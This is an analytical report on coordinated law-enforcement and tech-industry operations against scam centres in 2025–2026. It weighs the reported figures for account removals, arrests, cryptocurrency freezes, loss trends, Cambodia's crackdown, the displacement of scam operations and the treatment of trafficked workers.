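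In Washington, investigators from the FBI, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations gave the companies information about specific targets in Southeast Asia. The companies compared it with their own and each other's records, then acted against users who had broken their terms of service. This exchange between companies was the main change since March.

Suppose a victim in Ohio gives the FBI the web address of a fake trading platform. Silent Push can look for other scam sites on the same server, and the company that rents out the server can check who pays for it. If that customer signed up with a Gmail address, Google can examine the account. Coinbase can look for customers who sent money to the platform's wallets, some of whom may not yet know they are victims.

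### What each kind of company can cut off

Meta, Microsoft and Google can close accounts, including the email accounts that scammers use to register for other services. The Justice Department did not report what Apple or Google did in May, but both run app stores and could have removed fake trading apps.

Coinbase can freeze coins in its customers' accounts but not in wallets that the scammers control themselves, so it has to act while the money is passing through an account there. TRM Labs traces coins on the blockchain and can alert an exchange when they arrive, but it does not hold the money.

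Hosting companies can shut down the servers behind a fake trading platform. The Justice Department reported that companies had decommissioned servers and "colocation environments", which are data-centre spaces where customers keep their own machines. It gave no numbers and did not name the companies. Zenlayer is the obvious candidate, but Microsoft and Google also rent out servers.

SpaceX can disconnect a Starlink terminal, which can interrupt every scam at a site that depends on the terminal, whichever apps the workers use. Disconnecting it may also cut off captives trying to call for help.

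Some of these measures hurt scammers more than others. A social media profile is cheap to replace, but someone has to buy a new satellite terminal and smuggle it in. Frozen coins are a direct loss unless the owner can get them released. Operators who lose a server can restore their platform on another one if they kept a copy, though victims may become suspicious when their "investments" go offline.

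The Justice Department's list of companies did not include Telegram, which recruiters, scammers and launderers all use. The scammers could therefore keep an important channel even if every listed company cooperated fully.

### The results from May

Meta removed 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups from Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts. The Justice Department's total of more than 1.4 million "social media and email accounts" is consistent with the sum of these figures.

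At its average rate for 2025, Meta would have removed about 420,000 scam-centre accounts in two weeks. The May total is more than three times that, but Meta did not say when it began counting or whether the total included routine removals.

The Starlink figure is weaker evidence of what the operation achieved. Meta's summary lists "thousands of Starlink kits" among the results, but later attributes these disconnections to work Starlink was already doing. The number is probably a running total, and some of the terminals may have been disconnected before the Washington meeting.

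Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency. The Justice Department put the total for all companies at more than $3.8 million, so another firm may have frozen the rest. In 2025, Americans reported losing about $3.8 million to cryptocurrency investment fraud every five hours.

The Strike Force had restrained far larger sums through its own investigations, totalling $700 million according to the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. In May, The Hacker News (2026) covered that announcement and a separate crackdown that included raids in Dubai and 276 arrests.

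Meta reported that the Royal Thai Police had arrested 63 people, while the Justice Department counted seven arrests in Thailand. The department's statement covers only the Washington meetings, whereas Meta's covers both weeks. If Meta's figure includes those seven, the other 56 arrests happened during the Bangkok week or the days after it.

The timing supports this explanation. Fox News' *Meta leads largest-ever anti-scam operation with FBI and DOJ* reports that officials announced the 63 arrests on a Tuesday, probably 2 June. The department issued its statement the next day, so it had probably seen the higher number and reported only the results of its own event.

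Fox News also reports Meta's total of 84 arrests for the first three operations. This equals the 21 arrests from March plus the 63 from May, so Meta counted none from the December 2025 pilot, although the Thai police had obtained warrants for six suspects.

### October 2026: West Africa

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) hosted the fourth operation in London from 6 to 9 October. More than 100 people from 15 law enforcement agencies and 15 companies attended, according to the NCA's *NCA hosts international law enforcement and tech industry crackdown*. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) reports that ten countries took part. India, which had not been on the March list, participated, but the Justice Department did not specify what Indian investigators did, according to IANS's *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts*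 (2026).

*West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation* (Starks, 2026) lists 14 of the companies. OpenAI was among the newcomers and can close ChatGPT accounts that scammers use to write messages or forge documents. Binance, another cryptocurrency exchange, can freeze coins as Coinbase does, so scammers have one fewer alternative. Chainalysis and Elliptic trace cryptocurrency. The list does not include Telegram or LINE.

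The biggest change from the March week was that police from the countries where the scammers worked took part. Ghanaian and Nigerian officers worked with the companies and made arrests at home. Jeanine Pirro said the operation began with information from Meta (Martin, 2026, *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims ‘rescued’*).

Ghanaian police raided a compound in Sasaabi, outside Accra, where they arrested 19 people and seized 303 electronic devices. They also found 117 people whom the Justice Department described as trafficking victims. Investigators identified 89 people who had lost a total of about $8.3 million to the scammers. In Nigeria, police arrested nine people and seized 53 devices, according to Graphic Online's *19 Arrested, 303 devices seized*.

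In an early report, *FBI Busts 130 Ghanaian Scammers … $10m Losses Identified*, Owusu-Akyaw (2026) wrote on 9 October that the authorities had "arrested or detained" more than 130 people in Ghana. Addamah (2026), in *Ghana-US operation arrests 130 suspects over alleged $10 million internet fraud*, explained that this number included people whom traffickers had allegedly forced to work there. The 19 arrests and 117 trafficking victims total 136, which fits the early count. The 117 were waiting to return to Nigeria, so most of the "130 Ghanaian scammers" were probably neither Ghanaian nor working there by choice.

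The Justice Department described the 117 people as rescued. They were out of the compound, unlike the 300 Thais whom police had identified in March. But they had not yet gone home when the department announced the results, and it did not say what help they were receiving.

The total of 28 arrests excludes earlier raids at six locations in late September, which led to "scores of arrests". The department gave no exact figure for those arrests. Police also seized 129 devices and found 34 trafficking victims in the September raids.

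Meta removed more than 3.7 million accounts, Pages and Groups based in West Africa, most of which targeted people in the United States and Britain. The Department of Justice (2026) called this the largest removal of scam-centre accounts in the region. It credited the removals to the companies together, but Rob Cochrane of Meta gave the same figure for Facebook and Instagram alone. The department gave no breakdown by company, so it is unclear how many accounts, if any, the other firms removed.

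That total is about a third of the number of scam-centre accounts Meta removed worldwide in all of 2025. Very few of the accounts in it can have come from the compound in Sasaabi. Even if each of the 303 devices there had run 61 accounts, as the phones in the Prince Group documents did, the compound would have had only about 18,500 accounts, or 0.5 per cent of the total. Most of the accounts were therefore run by people other than those arrested.

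British officials could not yet say how many people in Britain or the United States the compounds had targeted, because specialists were still examining the devices. Those devices may be more useful than the arrests if they show who ran the compound and where the money went. The Strike Force has also charged scammers based in Africa who had ties to China, according to the Justice Department.

As in May, the companies acted voluntarily, and Pirro thanked them for it. Some members of Congress also want to impose legal duties. In February, Senators Ruben Gallego and Bernie Moreno introduced the SCAM Act, which would require social media companies to make a reasonable effort to verify their advertisers' identities. When Martin's news organisation asked whether Meta would verify all its advertisers, Cochrane pointed to the company's existing targets.

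### Why it is easier to find money than to seize it

The companies in London identified more than $11 million in "potentially freezable" funds, but officials did not disclose how much had been frozen. Matthew Floyd, a senior FBI official, said that "identifying the assets is the easy part".

A tracing firm can follow the coins from the wallet a victim paid, but an exchange can freeze them only while they are in one of its accounts. Scammers may withdraw them within minutes.

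To seize the coins, American investigators need probable cause, meaning enough evidence to reasonably link those particular coins to a crime. Launderers make this harder by mixing money from many victims and using other people's accounts. If the exchange is abroad, the Americans may also need help from a foreign court or police force. Floyd said the funds would become part of continuing investigations, so any seizures could come months after the joint week.

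### December 2026: back to Bangkok

Floyd also said in October that the agencies would meet regularly but had not settled how often. They met again less than two months later. *Coordinated scam center compound crackdown in Asia nets arrests, IP address disconnections* (Starks, 2026) reported on 7 December that the FBI, the Thai police, Meta, Silent Push and other companies had completed another week in Bangkok.

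FBI director Kash Patel announced 54 arrests in Thailand and Taiwan and a freeze on $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Meta deactivated 200,000 accounts. Investigators identified and notified a small number of new victims in the United States and Australia. Such warnings may prevent further payments, since some victims of investment fraud keep paying until someone convinces them that the platform is fake.

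Patel presented the week as part of Operation Blackout, the FBI's wider campaign, which he claims has seized more than $17 billion, according to IANS's *FBI chief Kash Patel says $17 bn seized* (2026).

Scam centres in Myanmar were one of the main targets, but no Myanmar officials attended. Unlike in Ghana, the partners therefore could not rely on local police to raid compounds, so they attacked the centres' internet infrastructure instead. Patel said this "significantly impacted" 45 scam centres but did not define the phrase, which could mean anything from a few hours offline to a lasting shutdown.

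### The 46 per cent fall in active IP addresses

The most detailed result comes from Silent Push, a security company that tracks the websites and servers criminals use. It identified 4,036 internet domains (names such as example.com) that it connected with the scam centres. A domain directs visitors to a server's IP address, or numerical internet address. Silent Push reported that the number of active IP addresses across these domains fell by 46 per cent during the joint week and the weeks of preparation before it.

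The company also reported that the partners had disrupted 2,874 "priority" IP addresses, but Starks's report gives no starting total. If those accounted for the entire drop in active addresses, the number fell from about 6,250 to about 3,400.

The 46 per cent fall in active addresses may differ from the share of scam sites that closed. A site with several addresses can stay online after losing some of them, and many sites can share one address. The count would also fall if scammers moved to new domains that Silent Push had not yet found. The figure does not measure how many people the scammers contacted or how much money they took.

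Some of the fall might have happened without the operation, because scammers often abandon websites after a short time. To estimate the operation's effect, researchers would need to compare these domains with similar ones that nobody had targeted. They would also need to count again after a month or two to see whether the scammers had found new servers.

Silent Push helped find the targets and reported the result, so it has an interest in showing success. Its business also depends on demand for this kind of tracking. No outside researcher appears to have checked the figure, though it may well be accurate.

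Michael Sweeney, a research director at Silent Push, argues that cutting off infrastructure has a "stickier" effect than repeatedly removing whatever scammers put up next. Without a connection, the people in a compound cannot reach their fake platforms or their victims. Sweeney also said, without giving figures in the published remarks, that scammers were running out of providers. That would make each disconnection harder to recover from. Compounds on the Thai border had allegedly switched providers before, turning to Starlink after Thailand's cuts in 2025.

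### The five operations compared

The table counts the two weeks in May as one operation, as the participants do. Patel called the December 2026 week the third major operation, counting only those under Operation Blackout.

The account totals do not form a reliable trend. Some include Pages and Groups, and the October total concerns a different region. Starks also notes that the work extends beyond the week itself, so each total may cover a different length of time. The fall from 1.4 million in May to 200,000 in December might mean that Meta had fewer scam-centre accounts left to find, or that the operation was shorter or focused more on internet connections.

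The table also leaves out Meta's other campaigns. In early December Meta announced that it had removed more than 1.8 million accounts in three months over suspected sextortion (Price, 2026, *Meta and feds target West African sextortion networks*). In these cases, scammers mainly from West Africa blackmail teenage boys and young men. This count may overlap with the October total, so the two should not simply be added together.

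| Operation | Meeting place | Removed by Meta | Arrests | Cryptocurrency and other funds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Bangkok | 59,000 accounts, Pages and Groups | None in Meta's count; six warrants | No figure | ThaiCERT, Fox News |
| March 2026 | Bangkok | More than 150,000 accounts | 21 | No figure | Axios |
| May 2026 | Washington and Bangkok | 1.4 million accounts, Pages and Groups | 63, probably including the seven counted in Washington | More than $3.8 million frozen | Meta, IRS |
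| October 2026 | London | More than 3.7 million accounts, Pages and Groups | 28, without the September raids | More than $11 million identified; amount frozen unknown | Starks, Martin |
| December 2026 | Bangkok | 200,000 accounts | 54 | $8.6 million frozen | Starks |

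## What happened to scam centres and to losses by late 2026

By December 2026, nobody had published figures that could show whether the joint weeks had reduced fraud. Reported losses were still rising in 2025, the last full year with data. Raids and arrests had emptied many large compounds in Cambodia and some in Myanmar, but scammers had reappeared at smaller sites and in other countries.

### Losses up to 2025

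Americans reported losing $3.96 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2023, $5.8 billion in 2024 and over $7.2 billion in 2025, according to FBI figures repeated in the IRS release. Growth slowed from 46 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025, but the joint weeks cannot have caused the slowdown, since the first took place in December 2025. Fox News gives a slightly higher FBI figure for 2025, more than $7.5 billion from nearly 72,000 complaints, or about $104,000 per complaint. The FBI may have added late complaints or defined the category slightly differently.

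The State Department's first estimate of what Americans lost in 2025 to all scam groups based in Southeast Asia was $12.5 billion. DeSombre (2026), the department's senior official for East Asia, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this figure was conservative. The US Treasury's estimate for 2024 was at least $10 billion, according to DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026). DeSombre also told the senators that the harm in 2025 was triple that of 2023. The FBI's figure for cryptocurrency investment fraud less than doubled over the same period, and DeSombre did not explain the difference in the testimony.

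Blockchain records offer a measure that doesn't depend on complaints. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that scammers worldwide received at least $14 billion in 2025, according to figures published by Asia Times. It first put the 2024 total at $9.9 billion, then raised it to $12 billion as it identified more of the scammers' wallets. Its estimates grow by 24 per cent on average from one report to the next, so it expects the 2025 total to pass $17 billion. The first figures for the two years show growth of 41 per cent, but the first figure for 2025 is only 17 per cent higher than the revised figure for 2024. The first figure for 2026 could therefore show a fall that disappears when Chainalysis revises it.

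Chainalysis also found that the average payment to scammers rose from $782 to $2,764. Together with the totals, this suggests that scammers received far fewer payments. If so, the number of victims could fall while losses rise.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI | $5.8 billion | Over $7.2 billion | IRS |
| American losses to scams based in Southeast Asia | At least $10 billion (Treasury) | $12.5 billion (State Department, first estimate) | DW, DeSombre |
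| Cryptocurrency received by scammers worldwide | $9.9 billion, later $12 billion | At least $14 billion, first estimate | Asia Times |

Estimates that include unreported losses are much higher. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee cite $196 billion for fraud of all kinds. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts Americans' losses to online crime in 2025 at over seven times what victims reported to the FBI. The federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to cryptocurrency losses as to the total. This estimate indicates the possible scale of the problem but not the trend, because it rises and falls with the number of people who complain.

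### Why the figures cannot yet show an effect

The FBI published its 2025 figures in spring 2026, so those for 2026 will probably not appear before spring 2027. Even then, they will be hard to interpret. An investment scam can last for months, so someone who met a scammer before the March operation may not have complained until the autumn. Successful warnings may also push reported losses up for a while. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency scam, and 77 per cent of those it reached had been unaware of the fraud. Some of them presumably then filed complaints.

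At the same time, Cambodia was raiding compounds, China was pressing for the arrest of their bosses, and scammers were getting better AI tools. If losses fall in 2026, the annual total won't show which of these mattered.

The March operation was also small compared with Meta's routine removals. Its 150,000 accounts were 1.4 per cent of the 10.9 million scam-centre accounts that Meta disabled in 2025, or about five days' worth. If losses fall in proportion to the accounts removed, the operation would have saved Americans at most 1.4 per cent of $7.2 billion, about $100 million. Reported losses rose by $1.4 billion between 2024 and 2025, so a change of that size would be too small to detect in the annual figures.

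But this calculation gives every account equal weight, and the police may have helped Meta find some accounts whose owners were about to receive a victim's savings. At $104,000 per complaint, closing 1,000 such accounts in time, less than 1% of those disabled in March, could also save about $100 million. This would prevent the losses only if the scammer and the victim had no other way to reach each other.

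Comparing losses by how scammers first reached their victims might reveal more than the national total. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, records this for each victim. According to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*, social media was the costliest route. PPC Land gives the FTC's losses by platform: $794 million for Facebook, $425 million for WhatsApp and $234 million for Instagram. Meta's three apps account for about $1.45 billion, or more than two-thirds of the social media total. If account removals work, losses that begin on these apps should fall relative to those that begin with a phone call or an email. The comparison would still not separate scam centres from other fraudsters, or free profiles from paid ads.

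The only figures for 2026 so far are officials' estimates of losses they prevented. In October, Trump said that federal agencies had warned over 10,000 Americans and prevented $1.6 billion in losses "at least this year", IANS reported. That is up to $160,000 for each person warned. By April, Operation Level Up had warned almost 9,000 people since 2024 and saved an estimated $562 million, or about $63,000 each. Trump's total may include other work, such as freezing money. Both totals depend on guesses about how much the victims would have gone on to pay.

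No independent study appears to have measured whether removing scammers' accounts reduces victims' losses. Researchers outside government have studied the raids more closely, mostly by interviewing survivors, visiting sites and reading job advertisements.

### KK Park and the Prince Group case

In October 2025 Myanmar's military raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds on the Thai border. Thousands of workers left compounds in Myanmar around that time, and the State Department paid for FBI agents to interview some of them in Thailand. Bedard (2026), a State Department official responsible for law enforcement programmes, told the Senate that American investigators had never before been able to question people straight out of the compounds. FBI and Thai staff also examined more than 8,000 phones and 1,500 hard drives. The evidence contributed to several American indictments and arrests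 of scam leaders and their helpers.

The raid produced more evidence than many account removals would, but it didn't end the scam industry there. The Thai news site Prachatai (2026) reported in June on the demolition of buildings at KK Park and Shwe Kokko, another enclave near Myawaddy, and concluded that the scammers had not gone away. The same month, a human rights group counted more than 5,300 people still trapped in scam centres near the Thai border, according to Memphis Sun's *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers near Thailand-Myanmar border*.

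The same October, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of the Prince Group, and the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the group. The Justice Department filed a civil forfeiture complaint against 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which it described as proceeds and tools of Chen's fraud. Chen was still at large. In January 2026 Cambodia sent him to China, and other alleged bosses followed.

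Mahtani (2026) reported in *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* that the fall of these tycoons quickly emptied the buildings they left behind. The British government estimated that one deserted site could have housed 20,000 workers. Chen's lawyers deny wrongdoing and were contesting the case in American courts in June.

Sending the bosses to China may have removed a source of evidence. DeSombre told senators that American officials were urging other governments not to send suspects to China, because the officials could not tell whether China imprisoned them, according to The Record's *State Department says Trump raised cyber scam compound issue with Xi* (2026). American officials had warned that Chinese police pursued gangs that cheated Chinese citizens and left alone those that cheated Americans. But DeSombre also said that China's crackdowns over the previous six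 months had reduced the number of compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar.

### Cambodia's crackdown

Cambodia began its largest campaign against the compounds in July 2025. By March 2026 the government claimed to have halved scam activity since the start of the year, and Prime Minister Hun Manet outlined a law that would make landlords and recruiters liable for links to scam operations. In late August the minister in charge announced that no compounds remained, according to Reuters' *Cambodia says no online scam compounds remain, experts skeptical* (2026). The authorities had acted against 624 sites and detained nearly 30,000 suspects.

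The government's figures of 30,000 suspects and 624 sites average about 48 suspects per site, so many of the sites must have been much smaller than the famous compounds. In March, the government had already claimed 30,000 arrests and deportations, which suggests that either few arrests followed or the two counts cover different things. It also said that 210,000 suspected foreign scammers had left voluntarily, about twice the usual estimate of the whole scam workforce in Cambodia. The estimate may have been far too low, or many of those who left may have had nothing to do with fraud.

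Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026) gives the most systematic outside check. Its researchers found evidence of state action at only 24 of the 86 compounds they had identified, and evidence of mass releases or escapes at another seven. They found neither at the remaining 55, or 64 per cent. Amnesty's own figure of more than 70 per cent bypassed includes the seven compounds with releases or escapes. Amnesty also interviewed people who had suffered abuse at three compounds after police had been there.

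Amnesty's count makes the minister's August claim less likely but can't disprove it. Amnesty did its interviews between July 2025 and April 2026, so the government would have had to close most of the known compounds in about four months after that. Cambodia rejects Amnesty's findings and accuses it of overlooking the scale of the campaign, according to JURIST's *Widespread abuses persist in Cambodia cyber-scam compounds despite crackdown* (2026). The government has not published a list of the sites it investigated that would let outsiders check the minister's claim.

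A recurring complaint is that scam centres are warned before raids. Survivors told Amnesty that managers put them on buses and drove them away before police came. *Raids across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers*, by Mech and Keeton-Olsen, reports that residents around Phnom Penh also saw many workers leave before the authorities arrived. In the Miami Herald, Julia Dickson, a researcher at a Washington think tank, called most of the crackdowns "quite performative".

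Jacob Sims, a Harvard fellow who studies crime in the region, told Reuters that international pressure had caused "real disruption" to the large compounds, but that the networks and their political protection could survive it. His view fits the evidence best, because Mahtani saw empty towers but Amnesty also listed many compounds where nobody could find any trace of the police.

### The Dubai raids of April 2026

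The clearest example of Meta's information contributing to raids came outside the joint weeks, in April 2026, when police in Dubai arrested 275 people and broke up at least nine scam centres. Thai police arrested one more suspect. The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security worked with them, and Meta provided "critical information", according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026), which doesn't specify what the information was.

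The FBI's San Diego office had opened the investigation in 2025. Agents interviewed victims and traced payments, and prosecutors charged six alleged managers and recruiters from three scam "companies". Four of the six were among those arrested.

The nine centres were fairly small, with about 30 arrests each. Fox News reported that each took in $6 million a year. The total, $54 million, is less than 1 per cent of what Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Police would need to close well over a thousand centres of that size for the centres' combined annual income to equal those losses.

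### Operation Blackout and the $17 billion

The FBI counts the Dubai raids as part of Operation Blackout. In May 2026, the campaign also included the Prince Group case, an investigation of the Tai Chang compound in Myanmar, and the arrest in Thailand of two suspects linked to a compound called Shunda. At that point, the FBI put its seizures at more than $8 billion. Four months later, DiMella (2026) reported roughly $17 billion in *Inside Operation Blackout*.

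About 88 per cent of the $17 billion appears to be Chen's bitcoin, which was worth about $15 billion when prosecutors filed their complaint in October 2025. By May it was worth about $8 billion, which explains the FBI's lower figure then. The Scam Center Strike Force had restrained another $1.08 billion by November 2026. Adding that to $15 billion gives about $16 billion, close to the announced total, so the FBI probably valued the coins at their 2025 price again. At the May price, the announced total would have been about $10 billion.

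The bitcoin case also began before the first joint week, so it cannot be a result of the joint weeks. FBI director Kash Patel described the $17 billion as "money we got back", but the government has to win the forfeiture case before it can pay any of the bitcoin to victims.

Patel's other claims also call for caution. At the same White House meeting in October, he said that the operation in Ghana and Nigeria had led to 300 arrests and the seizure of $15 million. The officials who ran it had announced 28 arrests and $11 million that they might be able to freeze. Patel may have included the raids of late September, for which the officials gave no exact total.

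### Where the scammers went

Senators and State Department officials agreed at the 6 August 2026 hearing that cracking down in one place often sends scammers to another, according to CyberScoop's *Capitol Hill wants to know if executive branch, foreign allies coordinated enough* (2026). DeSombre testified that some compounds closed by Cambodian police had reopened elsewhere in the country. The gangs were using smaller premises, but technology let them keep up the same intensity of fraud. Bedard said scammers were moving to hotels and residential areas, where police find them harder to detect. Even the Cambodian minister who declared the compounds gone said that groups had moved into guesthouses, flats, vehicles and coffee shops.

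A case in Vietnam provides the most direct evidence of a move abroad. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that in October police in Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners and one Vietnamese over a romance scam. The group had rented a hotel in June and brought its equipment and data from Cambodia. It avoided Vietnamese staff and victims, apparently to attract less attention from local police. Police estimate that the group took nearly $2 million.

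The connection is weaker elsewhere. Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026, and the authorities blamed gangs leaving Cambodia and Myanmar. *As Southeast Asia cracks down on scammers, a new base emerges* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that 130 Malaysians were detained after a raid on a scam centre in Pakistan. In October, an advertisement on a Telegram channel for jobs in Cambodia offered $4,000 to $5,000 a month for a "model" to work nights in Pakistan. Gangs usually hire such models for the video calls in romance scams.

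Not every scam centre outside Southeast Asia moved from there. When Senator Tim Kaine asked whether enforcement was driving gangs to the Americas, Bedard said that Nigeria, India and Jamaica had long had scam industries of their own. Bedard was more worried that Chinese gangs were exporting their methods. Patel's remark that the scammers "moved to Africa" therefore goes further than the evidence, at least for fraud in general. To measure displacement properly, researchers would have to trace specific bosses, workers or wallets from one country to another, as the Vietnamese police did with the equipment.

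Gangs that move lose their buildings, their local protectors and some of their staff, but starting again can be very cheap. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation would cost less than $4,000 to set up, using second-hand phones, and scripts and laundering services bought on Telegram. If each worker brings in $350 a day, as the United States Institute of Peace group assumed, the operators take in that much on the first day. Early takings are surely lower, but the cost of equipment alone won't keep many people out of the business.

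Experienced staff can also move. Analysts at Humanity Research Consultancy, a British group that studies the compounds, have seen more people on Telegram advertising the languages they speak, the countries they have targeted and the size of the teams they have run. Its director, Mina Chiang, compares this to a mature labour market. The Cambodian analyst Moses Ngeth, who examined 4,991 scam job advertisements posted between 2023 and 2026, observed that scam operations often follow workers to their home countries.

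### Cutting off money and connections

Supporters of the joint operations accept that closing an account only interrupts a scammer, but argue that taking away money, internet connections and leaders does lasting damage. DeSombre told the Senate that this was how to "break the criminal networks rather than merely temporarily disrupt them". In December, Silent Push made a similar case for attacking the compounds' internet infrastructure.

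Some results support it. The FBI gave SpaceX location data for scam sites in Myanmar, and the company suspended more than 7,000 Starlink terminals there. The US government also cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, from dollar accounts in 2025. The Treasury accused Huione of laundering more than $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, CyberScoop reported. In June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized systems used by Huione's laundering services.

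Yet scammers could still buy laundering services on Telegram in November 2026, according to Le's interview with Hieu. In September American prosecutors had seized another criminal marketplace, which IANS spells "Shinbee", and restrained $52 million. The trade evidently did not depend on Huione alone. The pressure may still have helped, since the remaining launderers may charge more or steal from their clients. A lasting rise in their fees would be good evidence that the policy works.

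Leaders may be harder to replace than launderers, but they have political protection. The New Lines Institute argues that lasting progress requires action against the industry's financial and political backers. In April 2026 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Kok An, a Cambodian senator, and 28 other people and companies. That month, Amnesty found that a dozen casinos linked to scam compounds had received state approval during the crackdown. Montse Ferrer of Amnesty judges success by whether the authorities prosecute those responsible and keep them from starting again, rather than by how many compounds have closed.

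### What happened to the freed workers

When Cambodia's compounds closed, thousands of foreign workers ended up on the streets of Phnom Penh without money or travel documents. Cambodia charged them $10 for every day they had overstayed their visas. For someone held for a year, that comes to $3,650, more than four times the monthly wage of $850 that recruiters had promised one Ugandan man. Embassies could ask the government to waive the fines, but this was slow. The country's only shelter for trafficking victims was full and had a waiting list of hundreds.

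Amnesty interviewed 73 people from 16 countries and concluded that all met the international definition of a trafficking victim. Cambodia had recognised none of them as victims. Police instead put many former workers in crowded immigration centres. One detainee wrote that drinking water was free for an hour a day and cost $2 at other times. An interior ministry spokesman told Mahtani that the authorities had rescued hundreds of thousands of scam workers and sent them home "with the utmost care". The 73 interviewees are not a random sample, but their accounts and Mahtani's reporting are hard to reconcile with the spokesman's statement.

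Scam operators have an interest in these people because they are already trained and urgently need money. Mark Taylor, a consultant who used to run an American-funded anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told Le that scam centre owners were trying to recruit stranded workers and that some workers were considering it. Ugandan survivors told Humanity Research Consultancy that some workers with debts had, after returning home, taken jobs with Chinese scam bosses in Madagascar, who offered large joining bonuses.

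Police also lose evidence when workers are treated poorly. American investigators learned from the interviews in Thailand how the compounds recruit, control and pay people, and confirmed much of it from the phones. The New Lines Institute likewise wants governments to treat protecting victims as a way to gather intelligence. People who fear fines and detention have less reason to come forward, and investigators miss what workers know when the authorities deport them without an interview.
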